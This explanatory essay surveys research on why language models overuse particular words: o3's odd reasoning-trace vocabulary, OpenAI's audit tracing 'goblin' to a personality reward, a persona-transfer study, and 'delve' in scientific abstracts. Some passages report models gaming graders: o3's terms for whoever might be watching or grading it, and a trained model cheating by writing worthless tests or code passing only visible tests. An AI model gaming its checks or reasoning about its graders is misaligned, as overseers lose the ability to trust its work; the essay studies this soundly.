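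According to *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on an open model for programming, gibberish usually earns low rewards and becomes less common early in reinforcement learning. Later it can become more common again, because some rollouts succeed despite containing it. Meta saw this mostly in long software engineering tasks. It stopped the rise by discarding every rollout that contained a token both rare in the vocabulary and very unlikely in context, with a probability below about one in 950,000.

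This is the most direct evidence for accidental reinforcement in a large training run, but Meta's gibberish was typically a run of improbable tokens, whereas o3 repeated the same few English words. Both remedies would also work better against a new habit than an established one. A word that makes up 3% of a trace is no longer improbable, so it would probably pass Meta's filter and keep its full credit under Lou and colleagues' method.

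Some training recipes include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which could also limit the use of such words. emanuelr, another commenter on 1a3orn's post, considers this a reason to doubt that drift goes very far. But the penalty is often tiny. At the weight Abdulsalam and colleagues used, a word that had become 60,000 times as likely would lose at most about 0.011 units of advantage per use, much less than the 0.076 it gains in the example above. Meta left the penalty out, as did Lou and colleagues.

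The other force is a penalty on length, which discourages useless tokens. One forum user expects such a penalty to eliminate most filler. Meta penalised long solutions to mathematics and coding problems, but only above a limit that it raised from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens during training. A few stray words in a trace well below the limit would incur no penalty.

In an experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, reinforcement learning kept meaningless steps rare, which looks like the opposite result. They trained a small model on an artificial language of 20 symbols, in which each symbol can expand into a longer string and that string can contract back. The model then had to reduce long strings to a single target symbol, and was rewarded if it reached the target in the right format. Because the rules are known, a program could check every step, and the model mostly learned valid ones.

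The researchers compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which keeps only the successful rollouts and trains the model to copy them in full. The resulting model still wrote many invalid steps. Because its training included no failed rollouts, the model could not learn that a step common in successes was just as common in failures.

The result is weaker evidence against accidental reinforcement than it seems. An invalid step in the artificial language can easily lead to the wrong symbol, so failed rollouts contain more such steps and GRPO suppresses them. A stray "marinade" in a chemistry trace may leave the answer unchanged, in which case it would be equally common in successes and failures, and GRPO would not systematically suppress it.

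The comparison also matters for how later models inherit habits, because companies select traces to train them much as rejection fine-tuning does. Meta trained a model with reinforcement learning, kept long traces that passed all the tests without tool errors, and used them to fine-tune the original checkpoint. Over three main rounds of this, the fine-tuned model's success rate on a software benchmark rose from 30% to 37% and then 43%. Because each round started from the original checkpoint, a habit could carry over only through the traces, and filtering those for passed tests and clean tool use would not remove an odd word.

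### What the timing suggests

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published by OpenAI, found that "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in o3's reinforcement learning and then became more common. Their meaning also changed, as they increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be checking or grading the model from outside the task.

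Accidental reinforcement can explain why the words became more frequent, but not why their meanings moved in the same direction. Drift fits better, and so does the possibility that the words are useful shorthand. A model that considers how a task will be graded may earn more reward, so training would favour that thought along with whatever word expresses it. "Watchers" is also close to ordinary English, and one commenter on 1a3orn's post thought it made perfect sense as a word for people who might be reading along. These terms are therefore poor evidence about meaningless words, though they show that a trace's vocabulary can change a great deal while the reward depends on results.

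o3 already used the stranger words before its safety training (one trace has "they can inspect vantage of conversation"), but according to one of the study's authors, most of the long repetitions appeared with that training.

If so, the idea that filler helps the model break out of a rut loses most of its support, because 1a3orn's main example is a long repetition of this kind. A reward for correct answers can hardly have selected for these loops if they were still rare when that part of training ended. For the same reason, they aren't evidence that the reward reinforced meaningless words by accident, although 1a3orn uses one to illustrate that idea. They need a separate explanation, perhaps that safety training made the model more likely to copy from its own context.

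A habit can become more common late in training whether or not it is useful. Both Meta's gibberish and the useful shortcuts in the artificial language did so. In that language, the model learned to replace "bae" with "a" in one step, although the rules require two (first "ae" to "c", then "bc" to "a"). Such shortcuts started to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook the ordinary steps after about 12,500. After reinforcement learning, the model solved some of the hardest problems within 16 attempts, though it had previously solved none of them in 1,024 attempts each.

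This shows that a reward for correct answers can produce a new and useful shorthand. However, the researchers made shortcuts valuable by allowing only 256 tokens per attempt, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time. They found the same effect in Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logic circuits in fewer steps under a similar limit. By contrast, "overshadow" and "illusions" don't obviously save o3 any tokens.

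Even writing that looks compressed may not save tokens. A forum user studied traces from DeepSeek V3.2, a model whose training did include a length penalty. In a puzzle about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and would have taken 89 with the full words. The user also found a Chinese phrase in which the model had replaced the right character with one that sounds like it, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically. The model was probably imitating the hurried notes of people in its training text. That explains clipped sentences and abbreviations well, but it doesn't explain "disclaim illusions", a phrase people don't write in their notes.

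If drift explains a model's strange wording, forcing the model back into ordinary language shouldn't hurt its performance. DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for keeping its reasoning in one language and reported slightly worse performance, as Jozdien points out in the comments on 1a3orn's post. 1a3orn concludes that drift can't be the whole explanation. But DeepSeek's reward measured the proportion of words in the target language. An English word like "marinade" would have counted toward that proportion, so the result is weak evidence about vocabulary like o3's.

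### Default or defect

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning normally produces such words or whether they are a sign that something went wrong. Jozdien holds that training for correct answers leads to strange traces fairly consistently unless developers act against it. The o3 study's co-author argues more narrowly in later discussions that words will shift in meaning by default, and that this alone could make traces hard to monitor, even without loops or a new language.

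The best evidence for this view comes from o3's training, where terms spread and changed meaning before any safety training. Meta independently saw gibberish increase in another family of models. Readable reasoning traces from other developers' models are not conclusive evidence against it. Anthropic's models used to be a popular example of naturally clear reasoning, but participants in the debate say it later emerged that the company's training had exposed some reasoning to the system that assigned rewards.

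Critics on the forum think that o3 had a poor training set-up, or at least an unlucky starting point. Their strongest example is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without first fine-tuning it on readable examples. If such training produced strange vocabulary by default, R1-Zero should show it. R1-Zero does mix languages, but one critic who has read many traces finds it much easier to follow than o3. In Jozdien's study, its average illegibility score was 4.59, slightly worse than R1's 4.30, but doubts about how the study ran R1 make the comparison uncertain.

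The critics can also cite Lou and colleagues, who found that giving less credit to improbable tokens improved accuracy. If stray words make a model worse, developers have good reason to remove them, and better methods may do so even if no one is trying to make the text readable.

One critic objects that the default view has become hard to test. If every strange trace counts as natural and every clear one as the result of hidden training, no observation could count against the view. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the critics if they attribute every strange trace to a bad set-up. Odd or meaningless text can spread without a reward that favours it, as it did in o3 and Meta's model. The example of R1-Zero suggests, however, that vocabulary as strange as o3's is not inevitable.

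Researchers could test the two views by fine-tuning copies of one base model on different sets of readable traces, then giving every copy the same reinforcement learning, with no reward or penalty for wording. If drift is the default, odd words should spread in every copy. If the starting point matters most, some copies should stay readable throughout.

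## The word "goblin" in ChatGPT, traced to a reward

Unlike o3's odd words, "goblin" appears in answers that users read, mostly in metaphors that make sense. In a forum post titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, pants2 complained of seeing the word three times in four messages, once in the warning that "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI can search its own training runs, and in April 2026 it published an audit that traced the habit to a reward for playful writing.

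### From user complaints to one personality

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that the use of "goblin" had risen 175% and the use of "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. A word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare, and the audit includes no rates per million tokens, so outsiders can't calculate an overrepresentation ratio.

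GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personalities. Users could choose among several, each with its own system prompt, an instruction that the model reads before the user's message. The prompt for "Nerdy" described a playful and wise mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing the share of mentions by the share of responses gives each group's rate relative to the ChatGPT average:

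- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7
- all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.342
- Nerdy relative to all others: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

The average number of mentions per response was thus about 78 times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere. Part of the gap could arise because people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. A few answers that repeat the word many times would also inflate a count of mentions.

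OpenAI argued that if the model were just following an internet trend, the word would be spread more evenly. This argument is fairly weak, because a model that had learned "goblin" from internet slang would also use it most when a prompt asked for playfulness. But the uneven spread still helped OpenAI decide where to look for the cause.

### What the reward favoured

OpenAI suspected that personality training was amplifying the word. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

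Comparing answers to the same task removes the most obvious confounder, the subject of the conversation. If a user asks about a fantasy game, all the answers being compared are about that game.

OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it examined. The smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring the creature words in 16. If the reward were unrelated to these words, so that each dataset was equally likely to go either way, a result of 16 or more out of 21 would occur about once in 75 tries. The same percentage across more datasets would be even rarer. However, OpenAI seems to have looked at several reward signals. If ten signals were all unrelated to the words, the chance that at least one would reach 16 out of 21 is about 12%. That matters less than usual here because the usage figures had already linked the words to Nerdy.

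The percentage also doesn't show how much higher the scores were, or whether the word itself earned the extra reward, since an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word such as "problem" and scoring the answer again, but it reports no such test. The distinction makes little difference to the model's vocabulary, because reinforcement learning generally credits the whole rollout.

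The audit doesn't say whether people or another model supplied the scores. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist interviewed for Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026), attributes the habit to human feedback on the quality of answers. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a similar guess that the blogger Scott Alexander made shortly before the audit came out. Alexander thought that models trying to write well fixate on one or two tricks, and that a couple of human raters must have liked this one. The audit confirms that training rewarded a trick of style too generously, but it doesn't mention any raters who liked goblins.

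### How the word spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but the word also became more common when that prompt was absent. To see whether the habit was transferring, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

An equal relative rise can still leave very different rates. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 40 per thousand responses with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.5 to 2 per thousand without it. The rate with the prompt would then be 20 times the rate without it, both before and after the rise. The softmax formula predicts this pattern for a rare word if training raises its score by the same amount in both settings.

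The figures from ChatGPT itself look quite different. OpenAI compared the rate of "goblin" in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality:

| Personality | Change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | slight fall | below 1 |

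Nerdy's rate grew about 24 times as much as Default's. If the other personalities together grew as Default did, and the 78-fold gap describes GPT-5.4, then Nerdy responses from GPT-5.2 mentioned goblins only about three times as often as other responses. Most of the gap would therefore have developed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which could not have happened if the word's use had grown by the same factor in every personality.

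The two findings can both be correct. OpenAI doesn't say which model or which part of training the tracked samples came from, and other training, such as a reward for a professional tone, may have made the word less common again in some settings. But the audit's evidence for transfer comes from training samples, and in the product the transfer to the default personality was much weaker than the phrase "nearly the same relative proportion" suggests.

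OpenAI also describes a slower way for the word to spread, through training data. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring rollouts contain a creature word, so the word becomes more frequent in later rollouts. Developers then reuse rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model learns the word again by imitation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of rollouts mention a goblin, and that the developers are twice as likely to keep these as other rollouts because they prefer high scores. Goblins then appear in 3.9% of the examples they keep. If fine-tuning brings the model to that rate and the developers repeat the process, the share rises to 7.5% and then to 14%. If they instead picked rollouts at random, the share would stay at about 2%, because imitation alone reproduces a habit without strengthening it. Imitation could still carry the word into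 new settings, for instance if the developers stored the answers without the Nerdy prompt.

The evidence for this route is that OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI gives no counts and doesn't report training a copy of the model without those examples, so the loop is plausible, but how much of the increase it caused is unknown.

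### What OpenAI removed, and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often when Nerdy disappeared. If former Nerdy users then saw as few goblins as everyone else, mentions would be expected to fall by about two thirds, based on the usage figures alone. Since GPT-5.4 had already been trained, this drop is evidence about the Nerdy prompt and can't show whether the cleaner training data works.

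GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside that personality. This is the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. Riedl notes that companies commit a data centre to a training run for months and may notice an unwanted habit only long after it has taken hold.

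When OpenAI's employees tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed the word "goblin", and the company added an instruction to the model's prompt. The instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduced on 28 April, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that it appeared twice in the prompt. So many people were talking about it that OpenAI published an explanation, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). The explanation included a command for running Codex without the ban.

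Arena, a site where users compare models, plotted how often creature words appeared across successive GPT models and confirmed the rise. Arena does not use OpenAI's instruction banning these words, so its users saw GPT-5.5 without it. Before the audit appeared, some readers had doubted that the habit existed. One suggested that a tester had banned a normal word because they did not know "gremlin" was an old engineering term for an unexplained fault.

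*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also reports a mostly unsuccessful attempt to provoke the habit through OpenAI's API. When asked ten times to name a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, while GPT-5.2 said "goblin" five times. Five GPT models mentioned goblins in only two of 50 conversations about fantasy and adventure. The post concluded that the habit probably didn't come from training on human feedback, because a habit learned that way should have shown up in such simple tests.

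The tests were poorly suited to finding it. A one-word answer has no room for a metaphor, and ten answers without a goblin are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The tone of the request also seems to matter. A commenter who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour reported goblins in every other turn of one conversation. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a language blog post, reports that the creatures appear in casual chats but not in the blogger's work with Codex, where they always write in an authoritative voice.

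No figures seem to have appeared for models that OpenAI trained entirely after the clean-up, so it is still unclear whether removing the reward and filtering the data ended the overuse of "goblin".

### Models trained to mention goblins

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a controlled test of when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. It proposes that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, which also influences its behaviour under every other prompt. A habit trained under a prompt that resembles the default should therefore spread, because the training changes the shared persona. A habit trained under a very different prompt should stay with that prompt, because the training changes only a local persona.

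The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, confirming and praising a user's answer, and writing code that passes only the tests it can see. For each behaviour, they trained a separate version of each model under each of 15 system prompts, making 120 trained models (2 × 4 × 15). The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", descriptions of an amnesiac and a competitor, a string of random characters, and the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

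To make the goblin examples, the researchers had Qwen3-4B answer 10,000 varied requests as a nerdy mentor who must include a goblin in every answer. They discarded answers without one and set aside 1,000 requests for testing. In one example, a user asks for the time in Perth and gets a reminder of "the ancient wisdom of the goblins".

The researchers then took two measurements for each model. The first, narrowness, is the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. A model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and an average of 50% under other prompts has a narrowness of 10 percentage points. The second is the distance between a prompt and the default, which the researchers measured before any fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model with each prompt, averaged its internal activations at the last input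 token, and calculated how much the direction of that average differed from the direction of the average without a system prompt.

Narrowness tended to increase with distance. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The squares of these values suggest that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. When the researchers used only the rank order of the prompts, the correlations fell to 0.60 and 0.47, so a few extreme prompts may contribute a good deal to the original correlations. Zhao and colleagues treat distance as a guide to which prompts will confine a habit more than others, not as a way to calculate how far it will spread.

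They also used activation patching to look for where in the network the habit comes from. While a fine-tuned model processed a request, they replaced its activations at one layer with those of the same model before fine-tuning. They did this either at the tokens of the system prompt and the header of the user's message, or at the tokens that open the assistant's reply, which are the same in every conversation. If "goblin" becomes rarer after the replacement, the activations they removed were helping to produce it.

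In models that mentioned goblins only under the training prompt, patching the system prompt reduced the mentions substantially, while patching the opening of the reply had little effect. The reverse was true in the model trained as "a helpful assistant", which mentioned goblins under other prompts too. The same relationship held for the habit of writing code that passes only visible tests. This fits the idea of a shared persona, because a habit attached to tokens that every conversation contains can appear under any prompt. But patching one layer removes only part of a habit. In one model trained to exploit visible tests, it reduced the rate of doing so from 72% to 46%.

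### How far the experiments fit OpenAI's case

The most relevant result seems at first to contradict the audit. Models that learned to mention goblins under one of three distinctive prompts did so in 63.8% of answers under that prompt, but in only 0.4% under others. For the sentence from OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the gap between the two rates was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit rarely appeared under other prompts. By contrast, when Qwen learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others.

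Part of the disagreement arises because narrowness is a difference between two rates, whereas OpenAI reported relative changes. The ratio of 63.8% to 0.4% is about 160, the same order of magnitude as the 78-fold gap in ChatGPT. If an untrained model mentioned goblins in one answer in 10,000, then 0.4% would be a fortyfold rise. A company with hundreds of millions of users would notice leakage on that scale, but in an experiment with 1,000 test requests it amounts to four answers.

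Goblins learned under a distinctive system prompt spread much further to other prompts if the model already mentioned them in ordinary conversation. Zhao and colleagues first trained models to mention goblins without any system prompt, which brought the rate of mentions under other prompts to 46.4%. They then trained the models on goblins again under one of the three distinctive prompts, and the rate rose to 68.0%. This second stage added about 22 points, whereas the same training on its own produced a rate of 0.4%.

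That could well describe OpenAI's situation. If ChatGPT's default personality already had some tendency to mention goblins, the Nerdy reward would have strengthened a habit the two personalities partly shared. The fine-tuning data could similarly give each new model the habit before its personality training begins. But every example in the researchers' first stage contained a goblin, and OpenAI's data can't have been anything like that.

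Distance from the default persona explains the goblin habit less well than the overall correlations suggest. In another experiment, the researchers used 8,000 ordinary web texts to train a model to respond under the Nerdy sentence as it would with no system prompt, which reduced the distance by 94%. When they then trained the model on flattery or on exploiting visible tests, those behaviors spread widely, as the theory predicts. But the narrowness of the goblin habit fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. A prompt can therefore be very close to the default by this measure and still confine most of a goblin habit.

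The goblin experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI blames reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues did run one reinforcement learning experiment, in which Qwen3-4B could get full marks on programming problems by writing its own worthless test. After training under a system prompt for an expert programmer, the model cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt, 41.8% without a system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. So a habit rewarded under one prompt can spread almost completely to others. The result may not apply to "goblin", however, because a programmer's prompt is plainer than a nerdy mentor's, and cheating on a test is a different kind of habit from using a figure of speech.

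That result also makes it doubtful that the ban in Codex could fully suppress a trained habit. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced acceptance to 26.2%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. An instruction may therefore suppress most of a habit without removing it, and users who run the model without the instruction will see the habit in full.

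A possible remedy is to penalise changes in the model's default behaviour while training it under a special prompt. When Zhao and colleagues added such a penalty to the training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, and its rate under the training prompt rose slightly. Mixing in answers that the original model gave without a system prompt worked about as well. Either method could in principle have let OpenAI keep a playful Nerdy personality without changing the others. With reinforcement learning, though, the penalty almost eliminated cheating even under the training prompt, so it might also prevent a model from learning a personality that its developers want.

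### Where the first goblins came from

A reward can only favour a word that already appears in some rollouts. OpenAI's comparison explains why "goblin" became more common, but not why the model used it in the first place, because the comparison starts with answers that already contained the word. The Nerdy prompt includes instructions to use playful language and acknowledges that the world is strange, which may be enough to make the model more likely to mention a creature. But the prompt doesn't mention goblins, and a model could be playful about many other things.

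According to the audit, which links to a Reddit discussion, the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. Users had noticed goblins by April 2025, about seven months before that model. Ace Linguist searched a personal chat history and found "gremlin" on 23 November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o. The word then appeared often in March and April 2025. "Goblin" first appeared on 27 March 2025, probably also from GPT-4o. One person's chats don't show how often the models used these words in general, and any model will sometimes write an ordinary English word. But if OpenAI began training the Nerdy personality after these conversations, its reward can't have introduced the word.

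Ace Linguist suspects that ChatGPT picked up the word from slang on Tumblr, where people have long called themselves gremlins and goblins, and on Reddit, where the usage spread. OpenAI made a deal in 2024 to train on Reddit's content, and reportedly made one with Tumblr's parent company that year. The blogger presents the connection as speculation, and couldn't find out whether the text arrived in time for GPT-4.5, which came out shortly before "goblin" became frequent. GPT-4.5 also can't explain the "gremlin" of November 2024, because it wasn't out yet. Both sites were public long before the deals, so earlier models could have learned the slang from ordinary web crawls.

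A commenter on pants2's post proposes engineering as the source instead. Engineers speak of "gremlins in the machine" when a system fails for hidden reasons, using one word for a whole kind of trouble. This fits "legal goblins", meaning hidden problems in a document, better than Tumblr's use of the word for people does, but it doesn't fit pigeons or raccoons. Ace Linguist has seen ChatGPT write about "raccoons in a trenchcoat", which sounds much more like internet humour. The model may have drawn on both traditions, since there is no reason to think the reward distinguished between them.

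Another suggestion, from a forum user, was that ChatGPT had copied a well-known blogger who called GPT-5 a "research goblin". The user withdrew it after learning of the complaints from April 2025, months before the blogger's post. Choosing among the remaining explanations would require counts of creature words in the output of GPT-4o and its predecessors, but OpenAI's published figures begin with the change at GPT-5.1.

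## The word "delve" and the preferences of human raters

OpenAI could trace "goblin" because it had access to its own rewards and training data. No such audit seems to exist for "delve", so outside researchers have had to work from published papers, open models and experiments with raters. Most of their results describe models from 2023 and 2024 rather than current ones.

### Excess words in scientific abstracts

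Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) studied words such as "delve" without using any model output. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, they borrowed a method from studies of deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They applied it to the words in 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024, taken from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it, so an abstract that repeats a word counts only once.

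The expected share for 2024 comes from 2021 and 2022. If a word became more common between those years, Kobak and colleagues assumed that it would keep rising at the same pace for two more years. If it became less common, they assumed that it would stay at its 2022 level. They then compared the actual share p with the expected share q in two ways:

- excess ratio: r = p / q
- excess gap: δ = p − q

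The ratio of observed to expected frequency was 28.0 for "delves", 13.8 for "underscores" and 10.7 for "showcasing". Among more common words, "potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, and "crucial" in 3.7 points more.

A word's frequency can jump like this for reasons other than language models. "Zika", for example, had a ratio of 40.4 in 2017. But 2024 had 454 excess words, compared with 190 in 2021. Nearly all the excess words of the pandemic, such as "remdesivir", named a subject, whereas 379 of those in 2024 were style words that could appear in a paper on any subject. Two thirds of these style words were verbs.

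The gaps also give a minimum for the share of abstracts that a model helped to write. Kobak and colleagues found that the share of abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer style words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate list of ten common words, the gap was 13.4 points. They averaged the two to get a lower bound of 13.5%.

Word frequencies can't show who wrote a particular abstract. A ratio of 28 means that about 27 in every 28 abstracts with "delves" are in excess of what earlier years would predict. But any one author may have used a model to polish a single sentence, or may have picked up the word from other papers. The ratio is also an average, so it is weaker evidence about an author who already used "delves" before 2022. A model may still have written an abstract that contains none of the overused words.

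### How Juzek and Ward found 21 words

To show that a model overuses a word, researchers also need to examine the model's own text. Juzek and Ward (2024) combined the two kinds of evidence in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*. They first compared PubMed abstracts from 2020 with those from early 2024 and listed the 50 words with the largest percentage increases, leaving out words such as "omicron" whose increase had an obvious explanation.

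They then had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write a new abstract from each summary. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in GPT-3.5's abstracts than in the originals. Although the use of "mash" in real papers had grown tenfold, it dropped out at this step because ChatGPT is not known to overuse it.

GPT-3.5 wrote "delves" 183 times per million words, about 570 times the rate of 0.32 per million in PubMed abstracts across all years. In real abstracts, the word's rate rose from 0.21 per million in 2020 to 14.4 in 2024.

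These figures allow a rough check on how well the generated abstracts represent scientists' use of language models. If scientists had published text like GPT-3.5's, the rise in each word's frequency should imply the same share of machine-written abstracts. The rise in "delves" implies about 8%, while the rise in "underscores" implies about 73%. "Underscores" rose from 4.5 to 45.2 per million, compared with 60.4 per million in GPT-3.5's abstracts. Scientists evidently used other models and prompts, or edited the results, so the ratio of 570 applies only to this model and task.

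### Architecture, algorithms and training text

Juzek and Ward considered several possible causes. Something in a model's architecture, or in an algorithm such as the one that splits text into tokens, might favour certain words. They could not test this on ChatGPT, so they used Meta's Llama 2, which comes as a base model and as a chat model with the same architecture. They measured per-word entropy on human abstracts and on GPT-3.5's versions. Lower entropy means that the text is more predictable for the model. An appendix repeats the test on two later generations:

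| Model | Base, human text | Base, GPT-3.5 text | Chat, human text | Chat, GPT-3.5 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.616 | 1.633 | 1.051 | 0.886 |
| Llama 3 | 1.862 | 1.928 | 1.174 | 1.165 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.854 | 1.838 | 1.731 | 1.653 |

In each generation, entropy falls more from the base model to the chat model for GPT-3.5's text than for human text. Since the architecture doesn't change, the extra fall must come from the training in between. This is only indirect evidence about "delve", because the measure covers whole abstracts, and GPT-3.5's abstracts differ from human ones in many ways besides these 21 words. The extra fall is also much smaller in the later models (about 0.06 in Llama 3.1, compared with 0.18 in Llama 2).

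Training text is harder to rule out as the cause because OpenAI has not published the text it used for ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward instead looked for the words in similar text to what it probably used. "Delves" occurs 3.2 times per million words in abstracts on arXiv, a site for scientific preprints, 0.8 times in a collection of mostly news text and 0.5 times in Wikipedia. If the training data resembled these sources, GPT-3.5's rate of 183 per million did not come from reproducing the word's frequency in that data.

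The same argument fails for a few other words. "Boasts" appears 14.1 times per million in the news collection and only 5.4 times in GPT-3.5's abstracts. "Surpasses" is almost three times as common on arXiv as in GPT-3.5's text. The model may just have carried these words from one kind of writing into another. The study also could not check whether the example answers used for ChatGPT's supervised fine-tuning were full of "delve", because it had no access to them.

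### An experiment in which raters disliked "delve"

The remaining possible cause was preference training. If raters tend to choose answers with certain words, the model learns to write those words more often. Juzek and Ward tried to reproduce the raters' task with 201 participants from India, recruited online. The participants chose between two abstracts of the same research, each about 100 words long. GPT-3.5 had written both, with instructions to use some of the 21 words in one and avoid them in the other. After Juzek and Ward excluded careless participants, 607 ratings of 30 pairs remained.

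The raters slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, contrary to the researchers' expectation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). While preparing the pairs, Juzek and Ward had noticed that GPT-3.5 kept putting "delve" in the first sentence, as in "This study delves into". They therefore analysed the 15 pairs with such an opening separately, which they had not originally planned to do. In these pairs, raters chose the abstract without the words about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). In the other 15, they chose the abstract with the words about 52% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.651).

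The word that participants seemed to dislike was "delve", the best-known example of an overused word. Juzek and Ward suspect that participants had learned to associate it with AI. If so, the result is weak evidence about the preferences of the people who rated answers for GPT-3.5 before the word became notorious.

The instruction to use particular words also led to clumsy writing. In one abstract, findings about spinal injuries "surpass previous knowledge", and a rater could reject the abstract for that phrase alone. The experiment therefore neither supports nor refutes the idea that raters caused the overuse.

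### The 2025 study

A year later, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, returned to the question with a newer model and a better experiment. They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to Llama 3.2-3B Base and to its Instruct version, and asked each to continue. This produced over two million words from each model. Some words were far more common in the Instruct model's text:

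| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The largest ratios are unreliable, because 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in a text of this size. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar and the Instruct model's continuations were too. The overall pattern is more reliable. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. The list also contains 28 of 32 words that earlier research had linked to language models.

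Most of this vocabulary therefore became overused after pretraining. The comparison can't show which later step caused the overuse, because the Instruct model had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer the words.

The researchers then had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords, this time without forcing any words into the text. They discarded versions that were too short, too long, or contained any of the 21 notorious words, which left 8,710. They scored each version by adding up its words' percentage increases from Base to Instruct and dividing by 1,000, so one "nuanced" adds about 8.3 and one "of" about 0.002. For each abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, and kept 30 pairs with large score differences and similar lengths.

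The researchers recruited 400 participants, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in such regions. Many failed attention checks or answered too quickly to have read the text. Excluding them left 213 people and 4,039 ratings.

The raters chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. This preference is significant in a chi-square test (p < 0.01), but the test treats every rating as independent, and each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that accounts for differences between people and between pairs, and report an estimate of 0.524 with a z-value of 33.2. That z-value tests the estimate against zero, but if raters had no preference, the estimate would be 0.5. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors from 0.5. A gap at least that large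 would arise by chance about one time in eight. The preference may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than Juzek and Ward conclude.

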